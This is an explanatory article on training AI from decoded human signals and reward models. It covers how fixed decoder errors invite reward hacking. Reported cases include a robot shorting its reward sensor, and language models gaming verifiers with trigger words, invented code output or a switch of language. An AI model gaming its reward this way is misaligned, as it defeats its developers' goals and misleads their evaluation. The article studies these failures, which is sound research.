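# Optimising against a learned decoder of human signals: how its errors and noise become exploitable

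## From a human signal to a reward

Many AI systems learn from *human signals*, which are any recordings from a person that carry information about their judgement, from a button press to a voltage on the scalp. Companies that make chatbots ask people which of two answers they prefer, websites log clicks, and some laboratories film faces or record brain activity while a person watches a robot work. A training algorithm needs a numerical reward, so developers train a second model, a *decoder*, to turn human signals, or the behaviour that would evoke them, into a reward score.

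The system in training is the *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action or answer in each situation. The *true reward* is the value its designers want from its behaviour, which they cannot measure directly at the scale that training needs. The decoder estimates the true reward, and the policy trains on that estimate, the *proxy reward*. Decoders make mistakes, and when one overestimates the true reward of some behaviour, training can push the policy towards that behaviour. The result is *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without a correspondingly high true reward. In experiments with language models, the true reward has risen at first and then fallen while the proxy reward kept rising.

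A human judgement changes a policy through several steps. A person sees a behaviour and forms a view of it, the view produces a signal, a sensor or an interface records the signal, the decoder scores the recording, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to score higher. Error can enter at every step, and the errors in a brain recording differ in form from those in a choice between two texts.

### A robot arm and a brain response

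An *error-related potential* is the brain's electrical response to noticing a mistake, whether the person's own or someone else's. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp, can detect it. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes its classic form as a negative peak over the front and centre of the head about 80 milliseconds after the error, followed by a larger positive wave between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The response is appealing as a source of reward because it is involuntary, so the person does not have to press or say anything.

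Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used the error-related potential as a robot's only reward. Seven people controlled a real robot arm with hand gestures of their own choosing, and the arm moved left, right or forward after each gesture. Only the person knew which movement they meant by the gesture. If they noticed the arm move the wrong way, their brain should have produced an error-related potential.

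Sixty-four electrodes on the scalp recorded voltages. Software cut out roughly one second of signal around the start of each movement, kept the slow frequencies (0.5 to 10 hertz) and merged the 64 channels into eight. It then passed 280 numbers to a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The team had trained this classifier on recordings of the same person watching preprogrammed movements, one in nine of which was wrong. The classifier judged every new movement twice, on two slightly shifted time windows. The robot received a reward of 1 if the classifier found no error in either window, and 0 otherwise.

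Other designs keep the classifier's uncertainty by computing the reward from $p$, the decoded probability that the viewer perceived an error. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) sets the reward to $1-p$. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) uses $0.5-p$, so the reward is zero when the decoder rates error and no error as equally likely.

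### A choice between two answers

For text, the signal is usually a choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Recording this choice as a click adds almost no measurement noise, but the click carries very little information. It does not show how much better the second answer was, or why.

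The standard way to get scores out of such choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Suppose that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The model gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

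Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an option's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. To fit the scores, developers adjust $r$ to make a large set of recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. In practice, $r$ is a pretrained language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

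Only differences between scores matter here. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. The simple formula also uses one score function for all annotators. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, the function can only give the two kinds of answer nearly equal scores, even though no individual annotator was undecided. Liu and colleagues count this variation between people among the basic statistical problems of the method.

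This kind of decoder is a *reward model*. Developers train it on past human signals, and it then scores behaviour with no person present.

### Turning a score into a changed policy

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward. In each situation, the policy takes an action and receives a reward, and the algorithm changes the policy to increase the total future reward. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) includes a tutorial on one common family of algorithms, which compares the result of each action with the reward expected from the policy in that situation. The algorithm makes an action more probable if it did better than expected and less probable if it did worse. This update doesn't depend on why the reward was high, so a bad answer that the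 decoder overrates is reinforced just as much as a good answer with the same score.

*Best-of-n* is a simpler way to use a decoder and leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The decoder has no influence when $n=1$ and a great deal when $n=1000$.

To compare such methods, researchers need a measure of how far optimisation has moved behaviour from its starting point, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which for a single prompt is

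$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the trained policy gives the first one 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gave once in a thousand times, the divergence is 6.9 nats. If the reference policy would never have given that answer, the divergence is infinite.

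When no two answers tie, the divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so the divergence grows slowly with the number of draws.

In reinforcement learning the divergence often appears in the objective itself. Liu and colleagues give the usual form, in which the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

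averaged over prompts. The constant $\tau$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. The reason for paying it is that reward models are imperfect, and a policy free to drift may come to exploit their weaknesses.

### Where error enters

The person giving the signal may have judged badly, or hardly at all. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid online workers while they questioned language models and rated the answers. On average, the workers looked more at the early part of an answer than at the rest. When two answers appeared side by side, they looked at different parts of the left and right answers, so the page layout alone affected what they read. Some workers barely read the answers but still produced preference labels that looked valid.

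A signal can also reflect something other than the judgement, and for error-related potentials the main alternative is surprise. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of people watching automated agents, found that one component of the response to an observed error was larger when the agent was usually reliable, presumably because its errors were less expected. However, error frequency does not fully explain the response. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* cites a virtual-reality experiment in which errors evoked a larger early response than correct actions, even when errors were more frequent. The actions were simple everyday ones, which viewers may expect to go right even after seeing many errors.

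Neuroscientists have the same argument about a related response, the one to feedback on an outcome. According to Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016) in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, one theory ties that response to outcomes worse than expected, and another ties it to any unexpected outcome, good or bad. The answer seems to depend partly on how the response is measured. *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks* reports that average voltage tracks whether the feedback was negative, while the distance between peaks tracks expectation. The difference matters for a policy trained on such a signal because, if the decoder partly detects surprise, a robot that fails in the way its viewer expects would draw a weaker response, and so a better reward, than one that fails unexpectedly.

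In the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, a heavy mental workload made viewers less aware of errors, and boredom shrank their response.

EEG electrodes then pick up the summed activity of very many neurons, along with muscle movement and electrical interference. *Human in the collaborative loop* explains that laboratories usually isolate an event-related response by averaging over many trials, which largely cancels the background noise. A decoder that has to reward one particular action can't average over a hundred repetitions, so it has to work from a single second of noisy signal.

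The decoder will misread some signals. In the experiment with the gesture-controlled arm, the classifier caught on average 87% of the arm's errors and correctly passed 93% of its correct movements. A missed error gives the robot a reward of 1 for a wrong movement, and a false alarm gives it 0 for a right one. The share of errors caught varied widely between people. For five of the seven, the classifier caught every error, but for the other two it caught only 50% and 57%, so for each of them about three wrong movements received full reward. These percentages are based on very few errors, since each person saw the arm make between four and seven mistakes in 60 movements.

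That is near the top of the range for brain signals. Across the 13 studies of human–robot collaboration reviewed by Achanccaray and colleagues, average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%.

Near-infrared recordings do worse. The technique shines infrared light through the forehead and measures changes in blood flow in the front of the brain, which lag the event by five to seven seconds. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people watching or controlling a robot arm, a simulated lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird, then trained classifiers to tell from the recordings how well the agent was doing. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected.

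| Classifier's task | Average F1, people in the training data | Range of F1, new people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes (near-optimal, suboptimal) | 67% | 44–54% | 50% |
| Three classes (adding worst-case) | 46% | 26–33% | 33% |

The classifiers did little better than chance on a new person, and often no better. Further training on a fifth of that person's own data raised the two-class score to between 52% and 57%. At these scores, a reward from such a decoder would be wrong very often.

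The drop for new people is one example of the last source of error, training data that don't cover the case the decoder is used on. Another is a change of task. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) reviews published waveforms and finds that the peaks and their timing differ even between similar tasks, so a decoder that works for one task may not work for another. Researchers also remove unclear trials from their data. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an EEG decoder that detects with 80.7% accuracy whether a person is satisfied with a generated image. Participants rated each image twice, and the study dropped trials where the two ratings disagreed. The figure therefore covers only consistent opinions, and a working system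 would also have to decode inconsistent ones.

Labels can also measure the wrong thing. In the near-infrared study, they were based on when the software made the agent fail, so a viewer who overlooked the failure, or thought the landing good enough, was still labelled as having seen bad performance. The classifier was learning to detect programmed failures rather than the viewer's opinion, though the two are related.

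Text decoders are not reliably better. On the choices Chang and colleagues collected, reward models given only the question and the two answers predicted the person's preference about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. The answers were hard to compare because good current models had written them and few contained obvious faults, but a policy that is already good produces mostly close cases like these.

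### Live decoding and reward models

The robot arm and the chatbot also differ in what their rewards are computed from. The arm was trained by *live decoding*, in which a person reacts to the policy's behaviour during training and a decoder $D$ converts that reaction into a reward. The chatbot's reward model $R$ scores the answer itself. If $y$ is the behaviour and $s$ the signal it evokes, the proxy reward is $D(s)$ for the arm and $R(y)$ for the chatbot.

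Under live decoding, a policy can influence $s$ only through a real person's reactions to its behaviour, so it can exploit only the decoder errors that such reactions can trigger. Some pattern of voltages might make the classifier output perfect satisfaction, but the policy cannot get that reward if no behaviour ever produces the pattern in a human head. It can still exploit cases where the viewer does not notice a mistake or is no longer surprised by a failure.

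A reward model has no such filter, so it scores any text, including texts that no annotator saw and that any annotator would have rejected on sight. Searching is also easier with a reward model. The sessions with the real arm took twelve minutes for 60 movements, or five judgements a minute, while a reward model can score answers for as long as the developer pays for computing time.

Live decoding can still select for the decoder's mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' system, which involves no training, a person looks at an image, and the program either accepts it or rewrites the prompt and tries again, depending on the EEG decoder's output. A wrong "unsatisfied" reading leads to one more attempt, whereas a wrong "satisfied" reading ends the process with a bad image. If the decoder had a one-in-five chance of accepting each bad image, independently of the others, it would accept one within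 five bad attempts about two-thirds of the time.

A reward can come from brain signals without anyone watching the policy train. Poole and Lee describe an experiment in which people compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and silently picked the better one. The interface then selected a clip at random, and the decoder used error-related potentials to detect when the selection was wrong. The decoder was only 67% accurate, but the researchers used the decoded preferences to fit a Bradley–Terry reward function. An ordinary algorithm then trained the policy on this function, as it would on any other reward model. The two 2025 robot studies that computed reward from $p$ are an intermediate case. They replayed EEG from an older public dataset, so their decoders read real human reactions, but to a different robot, and the people recorded never saw the policy being trained.

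## Which decoder errors change what the policy learns

Training uses many readings of each kind of behaviour, so what the policy learns depends mainly on the decoder's average reading for each kind. If an error shifts or shrinks all the averages alike, the best behaviour still has the highest average, but an error that raises one bad behaviour's average above those of the good ones changes what the policy learns. This can happen even if the bad behaviour was very rare in the decoder's test data.

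### Errors at fixed rates

The simplest kind of decoder classifies every act as either good (1) or bad (0). It misclassifies a good act with probability $\alpha$ and a bad act with probability $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is the same for all good acts, $\beta$ is the same for all bad acts, and errors are independent across classifications, the errors are *random noise*. The policy's behaviour then affects the chance of an error only through whether the act is good.

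A good act then has an average reading of $1-\alpha$, and a bad act has an average reading of $\beta$. If $r$ is the true reward (1 or 0) and $\tilde r$ the reading, both cases fit in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,r.$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.2$, the average proxy reward is 0.7 for a good act and 0.2 for a bad one. The errors have halved the gap, from 1 to 0.5, but the good act still scores higher. If a share $g$ of a policy's acts is good, its average proxy reward is $0.2+0.5g$, which rises with $g$, so the policy with the highest proxy reward also has the highest true reward.

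*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, calls the factor $J = 1-\alpha-\beta$ Youden's index, its name in statistics. When $J$ is positive, the good act still gets a higher reading than the bad one on average. When $J$ is zero, the readings contain no information about which act was taken, and when $J$ is negative, the bad act gets the higher average reading.

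For the brain-signal classifier that rewarded the gesture-controlled robot arm, $J$ averaged about 0.80. For the person whose classifier caught only half of the errors, $J$ would be about 0.43 if the classifier accepted correct movements at the average rate. Either value is high enough for the arm to learn the right movements, as long as the classifier misses every kind of wrong movement equally often.

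An exception arises when episodes vary in length, because the policy collects the constant $\beta$ in the equation as a bonus at every step, whatever it does. If all episodes are equally long, the bonus adds the same total to every policy's return and makes no difference. But suppose an episode ends when a robot completes its task, and only completion should be rewarded. A robot that finishes in one step earns 0.7 on average, while one that fumbles for ten steps and never finishes earns $10\times0.2=2$.

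A constant penalty has the opposite effect and encourages the policy to end early. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, trained policies on CartPole, a game in which the player balances a pole on a cart and gains 1 point per step, up to 200. They added noise that changed some of these points to −1. If the noise changes 70% of them, a step earns −0.4 on average, and the policy gets the most proxy reward by dropping the pole at once. At that noise level, a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm, averaged a score of 17.

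Fitting a reward model to comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in its scores. The constant is harmless when the model gives one score to each complete answer, but it could matter if a developer used the model to score every step of a task with no fixed length.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the two rates are known, a developer can undo their effect on the averages. Subtracting $\beta$ from a reading and dividing by $J$ gives a corrected score whose average equals the true reward. In the example, the two readings become

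$$\hat r(1)=\frac{1-0.2}{0.5}=1.6, \qquad \hat r(0)=\frac{0-0.2}{0.5}=-0.4.$$

A good act now averages $0.7\times1.6+0.3\times(-0.4)=1$, and a bad one averages $0.2\times1.6+0.8\times(-0.4)=0$. Wang and colleagues adapted this method from work on mislabelled training data. For rewards with more than two levels, they compute the corrected scores by inverting a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probability of each reading given each true reward.

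Correcting the scores increases their variance. The corrected scores lie two points apart instead of one, so the variance of a single score is four times as large (0.84 instead of 0.21 for a good act). In general, the correction multiplies the variance by $1/J^2$, which is 100 at $J=0.1$. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the optimal policy with corrected scores, and that the number of samples it needs grows at most in proportion to $1/J^2$.

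For a single decision with two reward levels, the correction can't change which act has the higher average, because it only multiplies every reading by 2 and subtracts 0.4. It helps when episodes vary in length, because it removes the constant offset in the readings. On CartPole at the 70% noise level, it raised the deep Q-network's score from 17 to 186. It can also help with three or more reward levels, where uneven confusion between the levels can put their average readings in the wrong order.

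The 2020 study also tested the method on Atari video games, with rewards reduced to −1, 0 and 1. Over five games, correcting rewards with estimated error rates raised scores by an average of 84.6% at 10% noise and 80.8% at 30% noise, compared with uncorrected rewards. But the correction lowered some scores. In Seaquest at 30% noise, the score fell from 409 to 262, and in Alien at 10% noise it fell slightly even though the correction used the exact error rates. Each figure is based on only about three training runs.

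The method estimates the decoder's error rates by collecting repeated readings of the same action in the same situation and treating the majority reading as the truth. This works for random noise, but if the decoder usually misreads an action, the majority reading is wrong and the method records the mistake as correct.

Later work applied the correction to language models. These experiments mostly use a *verifier*, an automatic checker of answers to maths or programming problems, instead of a decoder of human signals, but its errors reach the policy through the reward in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a version like the one above and another that needs only $\alpha$, and found the second more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi put the gain with real verifiers at 1.2 to 2.8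 points. According to the survey, common training algorithms compare each answer's reward with the average and spread of rewards for a group of answers to the same prompt, which cancels the correction unless developers apply it after that comparison.

### A behaviour that the decoder misreads

Now suppose there is one exception, a kind of bad act that the decoder reads as good with probability 0.8, perhaps because viewers rarely notice that mistake. Individual readings still vary at random, but their average stays too high however often the act recurs, so this is a *systematic error*.

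| Act | True reward | Average reading | Average corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary bad | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Misread bad | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The misread act scores 0.8 and the good act 0.7, so taking more readings only makes it more certain that the misread act ranks first. The correction assumes that the misread act has the same error rates as all the others, so it doubles the gap in the misread act's favour, with corrected scores of 1.2 and 1.0.

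Testing the decoder would barely reveal the problem. Suppose that half of the test data are good acts and half are bad, and that the misread act makes up 1% of the total. The decoder's accuracy is then 74.4%, compared with 75% without the weakness. The measured false approval rate among bad acts rises only from 20% to 21.2%, so $J$ is still about 0.49. But these figures apply only to the test data. Once training has made the misread act the policy's usual form of bad behaviour, the false approval rate approaches 80% and $J$ falls towards −0.1.

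### When nothing is known about the errors

The correction needs knowledge of how the decoder errs. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what a learner can achieve without any. Their *corrupt-reward decision problem* has a finite set of situations $s$, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for which situation follows which action. Each situation has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C$ turns it into the observed reward

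$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(R(s)\big).$$

The learner receives only the observed reward $\hat R$, but the designers care about the true reward $R$. The function $C$, which turns $R$ into $\hat R$, can differ from one situation to the next, so it can represent any systematic error. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

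The paper measures failure by *regret*, the amount by which a policy's total true reward falls short of the most that any policy could have collected. Its *no-free-lunch theorem* states that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world, where the true reward is $1-R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$. Both worlds produce the same observed rewards, so a policy behaves identically in them. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it collects $t-G$ in the mirror world.

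Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original world. The policy's regret there is $M-G$. In the mirror world the best possible total is $t-m$, so its regret is $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, the regret of the worst policy, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. So the robot can't tell whether the high reading in the shower is false or whether that reading is right and the reward for baking cakes is false.

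The theorem does not contradict the correction, because knowing the error rates rules out the mirror world, where the readings are the same but good and bad acts are swapped. With the rates from the example, the decoder in the mirror world would read good acts as bad with probability 0.8 and bad acts as good with probability 0.7. These add up to 1.5, so anyone who knows that the true rates are uniform and add up to less than 1 can rule that world out. Wang and colleagues similarly explain that the two results are compatible because their method assumes a particular random process for the errors, whereas the theorem allows any errors.

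Partial knowledge of the corruption may not be enough to protect a learner. Everitt and colleagues also considered worlds with plenty of true reward and no traps, where some situations are certain to be free of corruption and the number of corrupt ones is limited. Even there, a learner that weighed all the possible worlds and tried to compensate for corruption could suffer almost the maximum regret. The paper's positive results rely on richer feedback data or on *quantilisation*, which limits optimisation by choosing at random among high-scoring options.

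### Test error and regret

Developers usually know at least a decoder's average error on test data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that this error can guarantee very little about whether the policy the decoder scores highest has low regret. They measured the error as the average difference between the decoder's score and the true reward, as a share of the range of true rewards.

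A decoder with a small enough average error guarantees a policy with low regret if the test data include every combination of situation and action. How small the error must be depends on the rarest combination. For a single decision, suppose that every action makes up at least a share $d$ of the data and that the average error is $\varepsilon$. The policy chooses a worse action over the best one only if the decoder's errors on those two actions add up to at least the difference in true reward, which is the regret. Those two errors contribute at least $d$ times their sum to the average, so the regret is at most $\varepsilon/d$. If the rarest action makes up one millionth of the test data, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below one ten-millionth.

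The negative result requires only one bad policy whose behaviour is rare in the test data. Suppose the situation-action pairs this policy produces make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. A decoder that gives all these pairs the maximum score and is accurate everywhere else has an average error below $\varepsilon$, but the bad policy earns the highest possible proxy reward. Choosing better test data may not help, because if there are more than $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no behaviour in common, the behaviour of at least one must make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of any test set. Language models easily meet this condition because they can write bad answers in so many different ways.

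The theorem shows that some such decoders have low test error, but not how often ordinary training produces one. It assumes that the policy fully optimises the decoder's score. The paper also proves related results for training with a KL penalty.

Experiments suggest that the mismatch is common in practice, at least in a milder form. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 reward models. Another reward model, called the *gold reward model*, stood in for the true reward. The researchers compared each reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of test cases where it puts the better answer first, with the improvement it produced in the gold score. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so choosing the most accurate reward model did not reliably produce the best policy.

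### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Part of the explanation is that the same error can have different effects on different policies. Shang and colleagues analysed *policy gradient* training, the family of algorithms that reinforces answers scoring above the policy's average. In their simplest case, where a change to one answer does not spill over to others, the *logit* of answer $y$ (the internal number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

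$$\pi(y)\,\big(r_P(y)-V_P\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r_P(y)$ its proxy reward and $V_P$ the policy's average proxy reward. An answer gains quickly only if it scores above average and is already fairly probable. The paper derives five kinds of error from this.

| Error | Effect on the growth of true reward | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful, can lead to reward hacking | Training reaches the answer |
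| A bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful, can stall training | It starts out more probable than the best answer |
| A wrong score lies below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless | The answer is not the best one |
| A wrong score goes to a very improbable answer | Harmless for a limited time | Its initial probability is small enough for the length of training |
| A middling answer gets a low score | Can be helpful | It starts out more probable than the best answer |

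A decoder error can speed up learning if it lowers the reward for a mediocre answer that would otherwise delay the policy. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. Trained on the true reward, the policy first moved almost all its probability to the mediocre answer, because that answer was initially more likely than the best one, and stayed there for a long time. When the proxy reward for the mediocre answer was wrongly set to −1, the policy moved directly to the best answer. The paper proves that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability approaches zero.

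A similar effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two formal constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for meeting either one could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. The paper's appendix also contains cases where partial reward worked better, so having one easy constraint does not always make partial reward the worse choice.

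The "improbable answer" result guarantees that training on the proxy stays close to training on the true reward up to a chosen time $T$, provided the answer's initial probability is small enough. The largest initial probability allowed shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows, so the result gives no assurance about a long training run.

If the policy in the worked example starts with the good act at 50%, the ordinary bad act at 49% and the misread act at 1%, its average proxy reward is 0.456. By the formula, the good act's logit initially grows about 35 times as fast as the misread act's, so true reward rises. As the ordinary bad act disappears, the average approaches 0.7, which is the good act's own proxy reward, and the good act loses its advantage. The misread act, at 0.8, is still above average, and with enough training it becomes the policy's dominant choice.

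These results come from a simplified setting with one prompt, exactly calculated updates and a policy much simpler than a neural network. Shang and colleagues used the results to build a version of ranking accuracy that ignores mistakes among answers scoring below the policy's average. It usually predicted training outcomes better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with true improvement also stayed below 0.4.

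### Language models trained on flipped rewards

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on deliberately corrupted rewards. In the best-known example, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50% it learned nothing, as the formula for $J$ predicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4, so the formula does not explain every result.

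Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the learning process mathematically. In their model, the probability $p$ of a bad answer changes over time as

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the spread of the readings. Whenever $J$ is positive, $p$ eventually falls to zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. In their experiments with Qwen-2.5-3B on programming tasks, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

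Real training stops after a finite number of steps, though. At $J=0.3$, the programming runs ended with scores of about 15 or 16, compared with 20.8 without noise, and false approvals did more damage than false rejections. In other work that the survey covers, flipping just 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye), and noise lowered them by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise (El Mansouri and colleagues). *VIMPO* (2026) reports that flipping 25% of rewards lowered the scores of both training methods it compared.

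A KL penalty can make the loss of signal permanent. If noise multiplies all reward differences by a factor $J$, with $0<J<1$, maximising $J r-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ gives the same policy as maximising $r-(\tau/J)D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. At $J=0.5$, the effective penalty for moving away from the reference policy doubles, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards.

Some of the apparent robustness may also have little to do with the reward. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on entirely random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The survey lists several competing explanations, including that the model had already seen the test problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on spurious rewards worked only where a model was already strong at the task. It worked for Qwen2.5-7B in maths but not for Llama-3.1-8B, and neither model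 improved on difficult logic puzzles.

None of these flips depended on the answer's content. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards for whole questions, which rewarded wrong answers to those questions but didn't consistently reward any style of answer across questions. The experiments therefore tested random or nearly random noise, which gave the policy no fixed error to exploit.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models could not have memorised, and changed one thing about the verifier at a time. The table gives the share of new problems that each trained model solved at the first attempt. Before training, the shares were 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

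| Change to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
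| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last two errors both reward the use of a particular word, but they had very different results because models use the two words in different kinds of response. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly went on to reason correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code, invented the code's output and gave that as the answer.

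The effect of a verifier error also depends on how often the model already uses the phrase that triggers it. When the verifier accepted every answer containing "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers and was associated with wrong ones, the final score was 0.02 out of 1. "Let me verify" was just as strongly associated with wrong answers but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial answers. When the verifier accepted every answer containing that phrase instead, the phrase became less common during training and the model reached 0.89. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so accepting every answer that contained the word had no effect on it. This fits the prediction of Shang and colleagues that an error on an improbable answer is harmless for a while.

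The trigger also had to work reliably. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training slowed but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final policy's quality. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted nearly correct answers so that it accepted them only on one side of the correct value. This halved its mistakes but made the final policy worse, apparently because training now pushed answers consistently too high or consistently too low.

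Systematic rejection was much less damaging, because a model can learn to avoid it. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to do arithmetic in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make errors.

Errors can also be systematic without giving the policy a trick that works across problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct solutions to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the solutions were wrong, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. Zhu and Kang used similar labels in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, and found steady losses, reaching 9.8 points when every label came from the model's own wrong answers. The form of the correction that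 needs only $\alpha$ did not help in that experiment, even with the exact error rates.

Only some of the errors that occur naturally in verifiers have changed what the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to approve answers with a typical opening phrase. After training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another case, some faulty programs passed incomplete software tests, which raised the training reward by about 8 points. But the policy did not learn to produce more of those programs over 800 training steps, and its accuracy on held-out tests was unaffected.

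## How optimisation seeks out fixed errors

Random errors did limited damage in the flipped-reward experiments because no style of answer could reliably benefit from them. Developers fit a reward model to a limited number of human choices, each of which is partly random. Once trained, the model always gives the same answer the same score, so any error caused by this randomness becomes systematic.

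### How noise in the labels becomes fixed

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a developer asks five of them. The chance that at least three of the five pick B is 32%. If exactly three do, the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these choices put B ahead by $\log(3/2)\approx0.41$ points, whereas unlimited data would put A ahead by the same amount. Scoring the answers again does not correct the error, because B comes out ahead every time. If training instead collected a new person's choice at each step, A would win about 60% of the comparisons, and averaging them would eventually put A ahead.

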